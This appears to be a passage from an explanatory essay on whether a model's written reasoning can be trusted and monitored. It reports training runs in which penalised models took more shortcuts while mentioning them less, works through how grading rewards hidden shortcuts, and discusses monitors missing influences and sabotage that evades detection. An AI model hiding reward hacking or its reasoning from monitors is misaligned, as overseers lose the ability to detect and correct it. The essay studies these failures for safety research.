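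Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

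Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a batch of tasks at the start and 126 in a similar batch at the end. It would have left 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. If these figures are roughly right, the 61% drop came mostly from the model writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned. Tracking the words alone would have suggested that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it was getting worse.

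The model didn't need to plan any of this. Suppose a shortcut earns one point but loses it if the grader notices. If the grader notices 90% of the shortcuts the model mentions in its written steps and 30% of those it doesn't, a mentioned shortcut earns an average of 0.1 points and an unmentioned one earns 0.7. Training strengthens whatever earns more, so it will favour unmentioned shortcuts over mentioned ones. It would favour honest work only if that earned more than 0.7 points on average.

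Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, but we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Even when the penalty isn't applied to the text, a model may leave out what influenced its answer. Young recounts that when Chen and colleagues rewarded outcomes in training to make models exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. No penalty discouraged them from mentioning the hint, but if they could earn the reward without mentioning it, the training didn't encourage them to disclose it.

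### Explanation or evidence

Barez and colleagues conclude from omissions like these that reasoning text is not an explanation of a model's answer. They count a text as faithful only if it is sound, contains steps that the answer depends on, and includes everything relevant that influenced the answer. It doesn't need a line for every internal operation. But they argue that a model may follow several routes in parallel and that a single sequence of sentences can describe at most one of them, so the text will usually leave out something that matters.

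They also worry about how people use the text. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers involving chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. An engineer who reads "no obstacles ahead" in a self-driving car's chain of thought may look for the fault in the wrong part of the software.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, agree that the text is incomplete, but propose using a separate program to read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor can be useful even if the text omits some of the reasoning, and models that misbehave often write something as plain as "Let's hack".

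Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written steps might contain evidence of its reasoning. The model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, and it must do so when a task requires a long enough chain of dependent steps. They consider the tendency useful but fragile, and put more trust in the second reason.

In Young's tests, the five text hints changed the answer in about 34% of runs. If we assume that the text relied on a hint only when the answer had changed, Young's figures imply that the hint still changed the answer in about 14% of the runs where the text didn't rely on it. Text that doesn't rely on a hint is therefore some evidence that the hint didn't change the answer, but Barez and colleagues are right that this is a weak basis for trusting one particular medical or legal answer.

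A monitor is more likely to detect an influence if it reads many texts. If a model reports an influence 70% of the time, independently in each text, the chance that ten affected texts in a row all omit it is about six in a million. But a model may habitually omit some influences. When the hint was about an earlier conversation, GPT-OSS-120B's texts relied on it only 16.7% of the time. At that rate, all ten texts would omit it about 16% of the time. So the monitor would work well for influences that a model usually reports and badly for those it usually omits, and its users might not know in advance which are which.

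None of these figures tests the argument from necessity. Picking the option a professor favours doesn't take a long chain of steps, so a model can follow the hint whatever it writes. Korbak and colleagues also make this objection to hint tests, and Du's result supports it, since adding a cue reduced the model's need for its written steps. A fairer test would use tasks the model can't do without writing out its steps. Scott Emmons and colleagues reported in 2025 that models struggle to evade monitors on such tasks.

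Even then, the model only has to write out the steps it can't do internally. A model auditing a thousand payments might write out long calculations that it needs, but decide to skip one supplier because of a single remark in the prompt, which wouldn't require any written steps. Every line of the audit could be accurate and necessary, and the reader still wouldn't learn why that supplier was missing. Korbak and colleagues accept that harmless-looking reasoning might appear in the text while the incriminating part stays hidden. They hope that the most serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage that avoids detection, needs so much planning that the model has to write some of it down.

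That hope depends on how much a model can do without writing, and GPT-6 Astra's results on maths problems show that this is growing. The hope also depends on training. More than a year before Google described its accident, Korbak and colleagues warned that penalties and rewards applied to the reasoning could make it less faithful. They thought training the answers to look good might also change the reasoning, because the same internal connections produce both. They made no recommendation about whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems in it, but a company worried about its reputation might then train the text to look safe.
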